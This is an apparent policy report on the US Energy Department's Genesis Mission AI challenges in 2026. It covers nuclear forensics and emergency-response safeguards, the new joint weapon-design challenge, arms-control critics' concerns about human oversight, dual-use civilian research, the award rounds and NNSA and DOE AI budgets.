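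| Chain of custody, a record of everyone who handled a sample | Forensics | Show that nobody swapped or contaminated it | No |
| Expert oversight | Forensics | Let specialists question the result | No |
| Estimates of uncertainty | Emergency response and forensics | Show how unsure the system is | Only for emergency response |
| Confidence scores | Nonproliferation | Help analysts decide what to check first | Yes |

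Human approval only partly addresses Lin's warning, because an official who thinks the system is an oracle will approve whatever it recommends. Chain of custody is essential in a criminal case, but a model can still produce a wrong result from a correctly handled sample.

Expert oversight would probably help more, especially if specialists reached their own conclusions before seeing the AI's. Software can also show them which measurements led to the AI's answer. Emmons and colleagues did this for their isotope models and found that the models generally relied on the right peaks. But they point out that the technique explains an answer and does not show whether it is correct.

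Red-teaming addresses the problem most directly because it produces examples of the system being wrong. A president who had seen the software identify the wrong country with high confidence in an exercise would be less likely to trust it without question in a crisis. Numerical estimates of uncertainty are useful too, but there have been too few real nuclear attacks to check them against.

### Changes to the three challenges in July

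When the U.S. Department of Energy revised the whole list in July, it dropped the terms human approval, red-teaming, chain of custody and expert oversight from these three challenges. The department still wants "transparent, auditable AI" for emergencies and ways for analysts and AI to work together on nonproliferation. The forensics entry still mentions subject matter experts, but as one of NNSA's strengths, not as people who must oversee the system. A separate July entry on weapons experiments and production calls for "human-supervised" AI.

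NNSA may still have the safeguards, even though the list leaves them out. The list is a short public description, and the teams have procedures that it does not cover. DOE also used much of the space for new detail, such as the drones and forensic work on particle shapes, debris measurements in the field and device reconstruction. DOE could settle this by publishing the tests that each system must pass and the decisions that people must make.

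DOE also changed the stated scope of the nonproliferation challenge and renamed it "Detecting, Locating, Identifying, and Characterizing Proliferation Threats". The February version emphasized keeping material and information away from "rogue and dangerous actors". The July version is about nuclear weapons development by "our adversaries" and adds intelligence information to the data the AI would use. This may not be new work, because NNSA's 2027 budget request already includes research on monitoring the stockpiles of nuclear-armed countries.

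DOE narrowed the forensics challenge, removing "radiological" from its title and dropping any mention of dirty bombs, which use ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material. The new text focuses on material that could fuel a nuclear weapon and on debris from a nuclear explosion. DOE now promises to minimize current bottlenecks rather than eliminate bottlenecks lasting several days, but it still promises to cut emergency response from days to hours.

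## Designing weapons with AI: the challenge added in July 2026

The July list also includes a weapons challenge that had no counterpart in the February list, "Accelerating Design of Weapon Components and Systems". DOE shares it with the Department of War, and it covers both conventional and nuclear weapons. The two departments want AI models and agents to automate or shorten much of the design, simulation, testing and certification of weapons, and they promise to cut development "from years to months".

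The new challenge begins when engineers have only a list of requirements. This is an earlier stage than the one in DOE's February proposal for the handoff from design to production, which covered adjusting a design so that a plant could make it.

### From requirements to a design

Suppose a navy needs a large cast-steel hinge for a ship's hatch. It specifies the hatch's weight, the space available and the temperatures at which the hinge must work. Engineers would normally turn these requirements into a computer model by hand. Under the new plan, software would build a simulation in which it could vary features such as the thickness of the metal. It would divide each version of the hinge into a mesh of cells, with smaller cells where the stress changes sharply, and calculate whether the hinge bends or cracks.

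The software would also help choose physical tests. The U.S. Department of Energy wants tests with "high value-of-information", a term from decision theory for how much a test is likely to improve a decision. Suppose a lighter hinge would save $1 million but has a 20% chance of cracking in service, which would cost $10 million. Without a test, choosing the lighter hinge loses $1 million on average, so the engineers would stay with the heavier one. A test that reliably revealed the crack would let them adopt the lighter hinge in the 80% of cases where it is sound:

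value of the test = 0.8 × $1 million = $800,000

The result depends on the software's estimate of the risk, so an overconfident model undervalues the tests that could reveal its mistakes. If the software estimated the chance of a crack at 1%, the engineers would choose the lighter hinge anyway, and the same test would be worth only $90,000. The software would then recommend skipping the test if it cost $200,000.

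After the simulations and tests, the software would sort the results and direct experts to the most important ones. This could save a lot of time, since nobody can read thousands of simulation results closely. But the software might rank a serious problem low. Engineers could guard against this by checking a random sample of the low-ranked results.

The system would also record design choices, trade-offs and experts' decisions. This record may be one of the more useful parts of the plan for warheads, because engineers who refurbish a weapon 30 years later need to know why their predecessors chose a particular part.

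### Where people steer the work

An "orchestration layer", software that coordinates the separate tools, would let component designers, physicists and engineers monitor and steer the process. They could presumably change a requirement, reject a design or ask for another test.

The departments do not name a point at which the software must stop until someone approves the next step. DOE did name one in February for weapons experiments. Steering is a weaker safeguard than approval because a design can move ahead if nobody intervenes.

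This matters most for certification, the formal judgment that a weapon meets its requirements. The departments want to automate or streamline its time-consuming steps while preserving "rigor and validation standards". Software could set up a calculation or gather evidence without weakening any standard, but deciding whether the evidence is good enough is a different kind of step. The departments do not specify which steps they mean.

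Engineers can also test conventional weapons more fully than nuclear ones. An army can fire a new missile several times and compare the results with the simulations, so it may find a design mistake within months. The moratorium on explosive nuclear tests rules this out for a complete warhead. Success with conventional weapons would therefore be good evidence that the software can handle metal parts, heat and vibration, but weak evidence that it can handle a nuclear explosion.

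### Castings and forgings

The departments name only one specific bottleneck, large metal castings and forgings. A foundry makes a casting by pouring molten metal into a mould, and a forge presses or hammers hot metal into shape. A large casting can shrink unevenly, trap gas or crack as it cools, so the foundry may need several attempts. Simulating how the metal flows and cools could reduce the number of attempts. Design software might also find a shape that can be made without casting, much as NNSA's engineers printed the body of the Aires Tide test vehicle.

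The departments do not say which weapons need these parts. Large castings and forgings are common in ships, tanks and artillery, so this part of the challenge may be mostly about conventional weapons.

Better software would not add foundries, so if their number is the main constraint, faster design could just lengthen the queue for them. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists castings and forgings among the manufacturing capabilities the department wants to expand with loans and purchase commitments. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, blamed outsourcing for weaknesses in the defence industry and the wider supply chain. He wants new production methods instead of copies of the old ones.

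The emphasis on manufacturing may explain why DOE and the White House categorized the challenge differently. DOE lists it under "Protecting the Nation from Emerging Threats", while the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists it under "Building American Industrial Strength", next to microelectronics and industrial biology. The White House's description covers only components, whereas DOE's also covers "full systems".

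### Years into months

At a conference in January 2026, NNSA officials gave contractors a less ambitious estimate for nuclear weapons. They expected design and development time for a new weapon to fall by a factor of two to three, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *U.S. nuclear warhead agency to "go fast" to fill "deterrence gaps"* (2026). At that rate, the W93 would take between four and six and a half years instead of roughly 13. A timeline of months might be realistic for a single component, or for a conventional weapon with few new parts.

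The same account has a rare public figure on the speed of design work. Los Alamos and Livermore both reported that they had made warhead design computation 20 times faster. How much that helps depends on f, the share of the original schedule that computation took up:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/20)

If computation took a fifth of the schedule, making it 20 times faster would shorten the schedule by 19%. For that speedup to double the overall pace, computation would have to take 53% of the schedule, and to triple it, 70%. NNSA has not published computation's actual share. It probably expects some of the gain to come from other changes that officials discussed at the conference, including looser safety and construction rules.

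Officials there described the workforce as the greatest barrier to going faster, according to the Los Alamos Study Group. That is an argument for the new challenge, because software that sets up simulations would free scarce engineers for other work. But new engineers who never learn to set up a simulation themselves may not be able to tell when the software has done it badly.

### The case for a joint challenge, and who will pay

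The departments are working together mainly because each has something the other needs. The Department of War has "decades of validated data" and ways of checking models. DOE and NNSA have supercomputers, tested simulation codes and experts in physics-based machine learning.

Sharing would probably help most where each department's work depends on the other's, as with the W93 warhead and its new reentry shell. With a shared model of the warhead and shell, both departments could see sooner how a change to one affects the other. The Department of War's data would be less useful for the nuclear parts, which only DOE's laboratories design.

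The U.S. Department of Energy's other stated reason is competition. It argues that adversaries have a "clear intent" to speed up their own weapons development and that the United States "cannot risk falling behind". It gives no example of a foreign weapon or schedule.

As of early December 2026, neither department appears to have announced a budget or a lead laboratory for the challenge. FedScoop reported that the Department of War was on track to commit over $200 million to the Genesis Mission in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after. Those sums cover all of the department's Genesis work. Michael's examples were quantum computing, biomanufacturing and digital twins, and only digital twins are obviously connected to this challenge.

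Charles Ball, NNSA's senior adviser for AI, leads its work on the mission as a whole and gives strategic guidance to the laboratories and plants, according to Exchange Monitor's *Charles Ball appointed head of AI, Genesis Mission at NNSA*. He previously worked on threat reduction and arms control at the Pentagon. The agency has also hired Amazon's cloud company for a $10 million pilot to validate "core AI concepts", according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*. Neither the appointment nor the pilot is specific to weapon design.

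### How 26 challenges became 33

The White House announced the expanded list for a summit in Washington on 22 July 2026. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy coordinates the mission, and more than 15 agencies developed the challenges, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. FedScoop reported that the whole programme involves 20 agencies. Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, said the expansion had been in development for "a number of months".

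Several of the added challenges reflect the agencies that joined. The health department and the Department of Veterans Affairs brought medical challenges, and NASA brought space data and missions. The Department of Homeland Security's science directorate joined only in July, according to GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026), and wants AI to find weaknesses in the software that runs critical infrastructure.

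DOE's July list does not show which of its 33 challenges replaced earlier ones, so the counts here come from comparing titles and text. All 18 civilian challenges from February have recognizable successors. NNSA's eight became five, and ten entries look new: four on health, two on other biology, two on space, one on software and one on weapon design. FedScoop described some of the additions as subsets of existing challenges, so another reader might count fewer than ten.

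Four of NNSA's February challenges continue under the same or similar titles. The other four are no longer listed separately, but much of their content appears in a new challenge, "Accelerating Experimental, Design, Production, and Nuclear Deterrence Outcomes".

| February challenge | Closest July challenge | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Materials Discovery, Production, and Qualification for Strategic Deterrence | Accelerating Materials Discovery, Production, and Qualification for Strategic Deterrence | Same title |
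| Accelerating Nuclear Threat Assessment, Preparedness, and Response | Accelerating Nuclear Threat Assessment, Preparedness, and Response | Same title |
| Strengthening Deterrence Through Attribution of Nuclear and Radiological Signatures | Strengthening Deterrence Through Attribution of Nuclear Signatures | Similar title |
| Safeguarding Nuclear Materials from Proliferation Threats | Detecting, Locating, Identifying, and Characterizing Proliferation Threats | Similar title and much of the same text |
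| Increasing Experimental Capacity at Nuclear Research Facilities | Accelerating Experimental, Design, Production, and Nuclear Deterrence Outcomes | Inferred: close match on planning and scheduling experiments |
| Integrating Design and Production Operations for Nuclear Deterrence | Accelerating Experimental, Design, Production, and Nuclear Deterrence Outcomes | Inferred: both link design choices to manufacturing |
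| Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data and Research | Accelerating Experimental, Design, Production, and Nuclear Deterrence Outcomes | Inferred: use of "historical" information, but no plan to digitize it |
| Streamlining Production, Removing Red Tape, and Ensuring Safety in the Nuclear Enterprise | Accelerating Experimental, Design, Production, and Nuclear Deterrence Outcomes | Inferred, weakly: paperwork and planning, but no safety reviews |
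| None | Accelerating Design of Weapon Components and Systems | New, shared with the Department of War |

### The merged deterrence challenge

In the merged challenge, DOE proposes a set of linked AI tools for experiments, manufacturing and the stockpile. Some would help plan and schedule experiments and combine the measurements with simulations. Others would use the results and older records to compare designs, assess whether a plant could make a part and plan how to qualify it. They would also help with logistics and with evaluating weapons already in service.

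Combining these tasks makes some sense, because an experiment is more useful if its result reaches the people who design and make the part. The U.S. Department of Energy wants a "more responsive nuclear weapons enterprise" that can change how rival powers weigh their options. The department no longer calls for a "nuclear security enterprise twin" or a "facility operating system", although the new tools would do many of the same jobs.

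In February the Department of Energy also wanted software to turn old drawings into simulations, and it mentioned treaty verification as a benefit of the archive. The merged challenge covers neither and does not mention the safety basis. It also drops the February targets for safety paperwork and cataloguing without setting new ones, so Congress will find it harder to judge whether the work succeeds.

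DOE is clearer about human responsibility here than in the joint challenge. It calls for human supervision and also wants to keep weapon professionals responsible for "high-consequence technical judgment". DOE does not define that term, so someone will still have to decide which judgments it covers.

The two challenges overlap. Both cover the design of nuclear components and whole weapons, and both are meant to get more out of each test. A tool that sets up simulations of a warhead part could belong to either, so adding up spending by challenge could count some of it twice.

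### Why NNSA's share fell

NNSA's share of the list fell from 31% in February (eight of 26) to 18% in July (six of 33, counting the joint challenge). The number of challenges about making or maintaining US warheads fell from five to three.

These declines reflect how DOE drew up the list more than any change in the work. Adding a childhood cancer project to the list, for example, lowers the weapons share without taking anyone away from weapons work. If DOE had kept NNSA's eight February challenges separate and added only the weapon-design one, NNSA would have nine of 27, or 33%. The nine other new entries would reduce that to nine of 36, or 25%. Merging four NNSA entries into one lowers it further, to 18%.

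NNSA asked for $27.4 billion for nuclear weapons activities in fiscal year 2027, 13% more than Congress provided for 2026, according to the Arms Control Association. Only a small part of the request is for AI, but the overall increase does not suggest that the weapons programme is being scaled back.

The White House's July announcement made NNSA's part look even smaller. It described 18 challenges, only three of them NNSA's: weapon design, materials and forensics. It left out the merged challenge, which covers more of the weapons programme than any other challenge.

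### Reactions from arms-control specialists

Specialists have published little about this challenge. Most of their comments concern either the wider effort to build nuclear weapons faster or the use of AI in decisions to launch them.

Greg Mello of the Los Alamos Study Group raised the issue of speed in February, before the joint challenge existed, warning that new weapons would enter design and production with "zero public and congressional debate". As part of his evidence, he cited NNSA's overdue 2027 budget request. The request came out in April and hinted at three new weapons, so Congress did get some information, though little about the designs.

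Mello also reported that NNSA might make small numbers of new weapons for specific purposes, such as attacking deeply buried targets. AI-assisted design would probably make the most difference for these weapons, because if the military wanted only a few dozen, the slow output of the pit plants would matter less and design would take up more of the schedule. Supporters would see this as a way to answer a particular threat without enlarging the whole arsenal, while Mello would see it as making the weapons he most objects to easier to build.

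Tri-Valley CAREs, which monitors Livermore, worries that weapons work will speed up while public review stays as slow and limited as it is now. The group argued in its *Letter to the Editor, Pleasanton Weekly* that AI could let Livermore design weapons faster while "avoiding meaningful public oversight". It says about 89% of the laboratory's requested budget for 2027 is for nuclear weapons activities. Environmental reviews mostly concern buildings, emissions and waste, so residents have few formal ways to question a design that exists only on a computer, and Congress is the more realistic check at that stage.

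Herbert Lin, the Stanford researcher, sees AI as less of a break with the past. "AI is just another way of doing computers," he told Scientific American in June, and he said computers can help with everything in weapons. The laboratories have designed warheads with computers for decades. The new element would be software that sets up the simulations itself and helps decide which tests are worth doing.

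Two months after the list came out, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association published *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), which discusses AI and nuclear weapons but not weapon design. He sees the main danger as commanders under pressure trusting a machine's analysis over their own judgment. He wants nuclear-armed states to commit to human control over any use of the weapons, report regularly on AI in nuclear operations and allow independent audits. He warns that keeping a "human in the loop" is not enough, because governments have not agreed on what the phrase means.

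That criticism also applies to weapon design, since the two departments have not defined what it means to "monitor and steer" the software. Launch decisions are the more urgent concern because a commander might have minutes to question an AI system's advice, while an engineer might have weeks. But a design error could remain in the arsenal for decades.

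## The eighteen civilian challenges, their weapons uses and the funding

The eighteen February challenges outside NNSA's eight fall roughly into three groups: energy and infrastructure (seven), industry and computing (five), and discovery science (six). Weapons scientists could use some of the results, and the three weapons laboratories lead some of the projects. Civilian and weapons funding are mostly separate, because DOE's civilian offices paid for the open competition and NNSA has its own budget for AI.

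### What DOE wants from the civilian challenges

The energy and infrastructure challenges cover the power grid, reactors, fusion, underground energy, water, buildings and nuclear cleanup. They generally aim for cheaper energy and faster construction. According to IFP, DOE wants grid decisions to be 20 to 100 times faster. These include whether a new power plant can connect without overloading nearby lines, which engineers determine by simulating the grid under many conditions. At the target speed, simulations that would have taken 30 days would take between seven hours and a day and a half, though the plant might still have to wait years for someone to build a new line.

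The other energy challenges apply AI in a similar way, to predict something that is slow or expensive to measure. The Department of Energy (DOE) wants models of how oil, gas and hot water move through rock underground. Its *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which adds up AI spending across the department, says most of the remaining geothermal potential in the western United States is in places with no sign of it at the surface. DOE thinks drilling campaigns and better models could lead to more than a hundred discoveries there. For reactors, it is developing a small civilian counterpart to the weapons archive, an AI tool that gives companies access to engineering records from the Fast Flux Test Facility, an old test reactor.

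The industry and computing challenges cover manufacturing, biotechnology, critical minerals, microelectronics and data centres. DOE wants to move discoveries into factories sooner and depend less on foreign suppliers. IFP lists no numerical target for any of the five, but some projects DOE has since funded are more specific. A team led by the University of California San Diego plans to make the database of known RNA structures five times larger, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). RNA carries genetic instructions within cells, and the team wants to train AI on the structures to help engineer hardier crops and useful microbes.

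The discovery science challenges aim to speed up research itself, and cover quantum algorithms, quantum systems, new materials, automated laboratories, particle accelerators and fundamental physics. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, wants quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). That date is ambitious because the Department of Energy, in its 2027 budget request, described today's quantum computers as orders of magnitude short of what scientifically relevant calculations require.

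### How much of the science is dual use

Bahrad Sokhansanj, the former Livermore employee who says that much of this science is dual use, argues in Scientific American that the civilian challenges are closer to national security than they look. Self-sufficiency in minerals and manufacturing, he says, makes the country less dependent on others, and scientific leadership gives it influence. This is probably true, but it would apply to almost any successful research programme. His narrower argument, that particular technologies such as accelerators and advanced factories have other applications, is easier to test.

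Accelerators produce beams of fast particles, which scientists use to study matter or to make X-rays. In the civilian challenge, DOE wants AI to improve how laboratories design and operate accelerators. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is leading a project to build a shared AI platform that could run accelerators at several laboratories autonomously. Los Alamos already uses accelerators in weapons work, to take X-ray images of imploding warhead mock-ups.

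The transfer is still only a possibility, as there is no public example of civilian tuning software running the Los Alamos machine. The software would need some adapting, because a civilian accelerator can run for weeks and give it constant feedback, while the Los Alamos machine produces only a few very short pulses in each of its infrequent large tests.

Axios reports that the civilian goal in fusion is commercially viable power plants in the 2030s. Weapons scientists also need fusion experiments because matter under similarly extreme conditions generates most of the energy in a nuclear explosion, according to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

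Some kinds of fusion research are more closely linked to weapons than others. One Genesis project will build a digital twin of SPARC, a demonstration fusion machine from Commonwealth Fusion Systems. SPARC uses magnets to hold a hot gas far thinner than air, so its digital twin would be of little use to a warhead designer. Laser fusion is much closer to weapons physics because it compresses its fuel to very high density.

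Laser fusion provides evidence that civilian and weapons research overlap. With funding from NNSA's simulation programme, the three weapons laboratories built the AI agents that designed fuel capsules for fusion energy. Weapons money and expertise thus helped civilian research. This example does not show that a civilian fusion project has improved a warhead, although the same agents might later help with weapons work.

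DOE wants AI to find materials that have a specified property, such as strength at high temperature. The automated laboratories challenge would supply robots to test the candidates and software to choose the experiments. NNSA proposes a similar cycle of simulation and robotic testing for warhead materials.

The method would transfer to weapons work more easily than the results. Software that chooses the next experiment could be used for both batteries and plutonium, but a model trained on battery materials can't predict how plutonium ages, and a robot built for an ordinary laboratory may not fit in a glovebox. NNSA could also get much of this technology from companies. IFP reports that national laboratories pioneered automated materials research, and that startups such as Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs have since raised significant capital to develop it. Weapons scientists could therefore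 get the technology even if they were kept out of the civilian challenge.

Quantum computing is one of two cases that Sokhansanj did not mention but that support his argument at least as well. According to the Department of Energy, NNSA's weapons programme is spending $11 million on quantum research in fiscal year 2026 and has requested the same amount for 2027, partly to develop algorithms for classified stockpile work. The programme therefore already funds the same type of research as the civilian quantum challenges.

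The other case is a Genesis project led by Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, to design microchips that survive in space, extreme cold and high radiation. Warheads also need radiation-hardened chips, which Sandia makes. The Department of Energy mentions no military use for the Fermilab project, and its uses in civilian satellites and physics detectors are enough to justify it. Even so, Sandia would have an obvious reason to try a method that sped up the design of such chips.

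None of these cases shows that a result from a civilian Genesis challenge has gone into a warhead. That is weak evidence that it won't happen, because DOE selected the first large group of projects only in July 2026. Outsiders also might not notice if it did, since a weapons laboratory can copy published software onto a classified network without disclosing its use.

The most likely route is probably the mission's shared computing platform. In July, Gil said NNSA would combine shared AI infrastructure with research on its own missions, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Gil* (2026). If a university team improves an agent that sets up simulations, and DOE adds it to the platform, weapons scientists may be able to use a version of it without working with the team.

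### Sokhansanj's safeguards

Sokhansanj told Scientific American that if DOE speeds up science, some of the results could be dangerous. He gave the example of biology research that might reveal how to make a biological weapon. He suggested that DOE spend part of the Genesis money on countermeasures, and on cybersecurity to keep hackers from stealing sensitive findings.

Cybersecurity would help more with work meant to stay secret than with the open projects, most of which universities lead and will presumably publish. Before those results are published, DOE would need to ask whether they could help someone make a weapon. Countermeasures, such as better detection or treatments, would be useful even if a dangerous finding got out, but they can take years to develop.

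DOE already does some related work. NNSA's 2027 request includes money for a repeatable way to assess how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability and what that means for information security. This work addresses nuclear risks, not the biological ones Sokhansanj described. DOE's office for energy cybersecurity and emergency response intends to do more against hostile uses of AI, but DOE requested $17.8 million for the office's AI work in 2027, down from $25.5 million the year before.

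### An open competition run by civilian offices

In March 2026, DOE issued a request for applications (RFA) for research teams to compete for $293.76 million. According to the official notice, DOE's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), six civilian offices offered the money, and NNSA was not among them. The six offices are responsible for science, critical minerals, environmental cleanup, nuclear energy, electricity, and oil, gas and geothermal energy.

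Of the RFA's 21 topics, 17 came from the 26 challenges and four covered needs shared across the mission, according to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026). The fields in the notice range from biotechnology to discovery science, and none corresponds to warheads or nuclear security. If DOE left out all eight of NNSA's challenges, it must also have left out one of the 18 civilian ones.

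The missing civilian challenge was probably the one on buildings, though the evidence is indirect. Buildings do not fit well into the notice's fields, and DOE has requested no AI money for its building technologies programme in 2027, after $11.5 million in 2026.

Teams could apply for two sizes of award. A Phase I project gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to show that AI gives a measurable advantage in some piece of research. After six months, DOE decides whether the team may apply for Phase II, which lasts three years and pays about three to five times as much per year. The Department of Energy calculates the usual range like this:

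smallest Phase II award = $500,000 × 12/9 × 3 × 3 years = $6 million

largest Phase II award = $750,000 × 12/9 × 5 × 3 years = $15 million

DOE expects only a small fraction of Phase I teams to win a Phase II award, and the other projects will end. This is a sensible way to try many ideas cheaply. But nine months is short for an experiment that needs new equipment, so the format favours teams that already have their data and instruments.

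The funding terms would not suit most weapons work. Lead researchers do not have to be US citizens, foreign institutions can join US-led teams, and DOE may add successful models to the American Science Cloud, its planned computing service for scientists. A project that needed classified warhead designs could not run under these terms.

The RFA therefore shows that DOE did not open NNSA's challenges to this competition, but they may still have funding. NNSA can assign work directly to the contractors that run its laboratories and plants, without a public call. The Department of Energy (2026) also describes the challenges as the work of joint teams from its own offices and NNSA. The Aires Tide test vehicle, for example, went ahead outside the RFA, months before DOE selected the first RFA projects.

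### The July and October awards

DOE announced the first results on 22 July 2026, selecting 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, DOE and NNSA laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Including those that don't lead a project, 157 companies belong to at least one team.

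The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI to build and run nuclear facilities faster and at lower cost. It is almost certainly Prometheus, which Idaho National Laboratory leads. Penn State, one of the partners, describes Prometheus as the first Phase II award. The $60 million is four times the top of DOE's usual range and well above the $16 million maximum in the official notice.

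On 8 October, the Department of Energy (DOE) added 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million and six Phase I projects. They include work on geothermal reservoirs, rare-earth extraction, enzymes and the physics of quarks. DOE gave the first-year total as 297 projects, but the 278 announced in July and these 18 make 296. DOE may have counted Prometheus separately from the 278, although the July announcement seems to include it, or it may have added one project between the two announcements.

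The awards would total more than the $293.76 million on offer, probably because the Phase II figures cover three years, while the RFA total covers only money that DOE already had. Prometheus and the 12 October projects, which are in Phase II, come to $219 million. Roughly 280 Phase I projects would cost another $140 million to $210 million, bringing the total to at least $359 million. If DOE pays a third of each Phase II award per year, those awards cost $73 million in the first year, and the whole programme fits within the budget.

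On that assumption, about $146 million of the announced Phase II money depends on future decisions by Congress. The Department of Energy warned applicants that funding in later years would depend on appropriations.

In December 2025, DOE had announced an earlier round of $320 million for AI projects, largely at national laboratories, including $30 million for Argonne, as Zhang reported at the time. That round mostly paid for the platform that the RFA teams will use.

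Both rounds are much smaller than the $5 billion or more that federal agencies have committed to Genesis, according to Wilkinson's (2026) FedScoop article, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. That total dominated the news in July, and the RFA is equivalent to about 6% of it. The total is easy to confuse with the funding rounds, and the Albuquerque Journal's summary of Horwath's article on the awards refers to "the DOE's $5 billion Genesis Mission".

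It is unclear how much of the $5 billion is new money, because agencies could count existing programmes. On the day of the pledge, the White House's senior science adviser told lawmakers that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Companies have separately committed $2.5 billion, mostly in computing time and access to AI models.

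### Civilian projects at the weapons laboratories

Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 projects between them, and Livermore will lead ten. If all 23 are among the July awards, these three weapons laboratories lead about a quarter of the 87 projects that went to laboratories.

Horwath names only civilian subjects for Los Alamos and Sandia, and civilian offices are paying for the work. The weapons laboratories have long done this kind of research alongside their main work, partly because they have the computers, the specialists and the permission to handle hazardous materials. Even the warhead plants could have applied, because the Department of Energy treated them as national laboratories, as it did any site with the same type of operating contract.

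The number of projects at Los Alamos is therefore a poor guide to how much Genesis money goes to weapons. Tri-Valley CAREs' point about shared staff and computers is reasonable, but the effect is probably small. Ten projects funded at the top of the Phase I range would bring Livermore and its partners a combined $7.5 million.

### What NNSA spends on AI

DOE does not publish a separate budget for NNSA's part of Genesis. The closest figures are in its table of AI spending. They cover all AI work, including purchases of commercial tools, so they are an upper limit on what NNSA spends on Genesis from these accounts.

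| AI spending, $ million | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA weapons activities | 118.3 | 219.8 | 161.6 |
| NNSA nonproliferation | 47.9 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| NNSA naval reactors | 9.4 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| All NNSA | 175.6 | 282.6 | 224.7 |
| Office of Science | 274.0 | 372.7 | 370.4 |
| New Office of AI and Quantum | None | None | 1,200.0 |
| All DOE | 769.0 | 888.9 | 1,969.0 |

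NNSA accounts for 32% of DOE's AI spending in 2026, close to its 31% share of the February challenges, so the weapons challenges are not short of AI money compared with the civilian ones. Some of NNSA's AI money pays for pilot projects called AI for Nuclear Security. In 2027, the projects' second year, NNSA plans to develop and validate them further and put several of the resulting tools into early production use.

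Weapons AI spending may drop in 2027 because the 2026 figure includes the one-off $115 million for AI that NNSA received under the July 2025 law. If so, the rest of the 2026 spending was about $105 million, and the 2027 request would be more than 50% above that. According to IFP, the same law gave DOE $150 million for civilian AI research, so NNSA received 43% of the AI money that the law gave the department.

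NNSA's request of $27.4 billion for 2027 covers all its weapons activities, including seven warhead modernization programmes, pit production, construction, guards and secure transport. About 0.6% of it is for AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the request is 35% above the regular 2026 appropriation, or 13% above the 2026 total including one-off money from the 2025 law. Most of the increase is for factories, buildings and research that NNSA would want even without Genesis.

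### What Congress has done

The White House asked for $1.2 billion in 2027 for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would buy AI supercomputers and support Genesis. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would instead allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work in three DOE offices, Wilkinson reported.

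As of late November, Congress had not passed a final 2027 budget for DOE. The department and its laboratories are operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary measure that expires at midnight on 11 December. Existing projects can continue for now, but DOE cannot count on the new office or on an increase for NNSA.

Gil has spent months lobbying for more funding. He told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding" and that a mission meant to last ten years could not achieve its full ambition unless Congress adopted it as its own. IFP also wants Congress to provide more money, but only once DOE has set clear goals and a spending plan. It points out that AI research at the national laboratories has usually had bipartisan support.

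### Whether Genesis takes money from other science

Some scientists and policy groups worry that the Department of Energy (DOE) is funding Genesis at the expense of other research. They have reason to, because DOE's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requested $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, $1.1 billion less than in 2026, and made AI and Genesis a primary focus of the smaller budget.

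The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, criticized the plan in *DOE’s FY27 Budget Request*, saying DOE would replace climate research with work on AI, high-performance computing, quantum science, fusion and critical minerals. The group put the cut at 15%, although it is about 13% by DOE's own figures. Liu (2026) writes in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that cuts could also harm Genesis itself, because the agencies leading the government's AI work face significant reductions.

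In an interview about the mission's first year, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. He says Genesis needs additional money and that he is asking Congress for it.

Whether he is right depends partly on what counts as diverting. The Office of Science's AI spending would fall by 0.6% in 2027, while the rest of its spending would fall by about 14%. DOE would largely be protecting AI from the cuts, but the budget does not show it using the savings to increase the office's AI spending.

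But the request would give the new AI and quantum office $1.2 billion, close to the $1.1 billion it would cut from the Office of Science, so across the department it looks like a shift from general research to AI and quantum computing. The shift is smaller than it appears from the totals, because some of the new money would run supercomputers that other scientists also use. Congress has so far blocked that part of the plan by rejecting the new office.

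Critics have a stronger case on the money already spent. According to IFP, DOE funded most of the Genesis awards from its regular annual budget, mainly through the Office of Science or funds that laboratories set aside for their own research. That money could otherwise have supported scientists whose work does not involve AI. Some of the winners would probably have received DOE grants anyway, so the loss to other research is smaller than the value of the awards. DOE could help settle the argument by publishing how much each research programme contributed to the RFA and which grants the programme reduced or postponed as a result.
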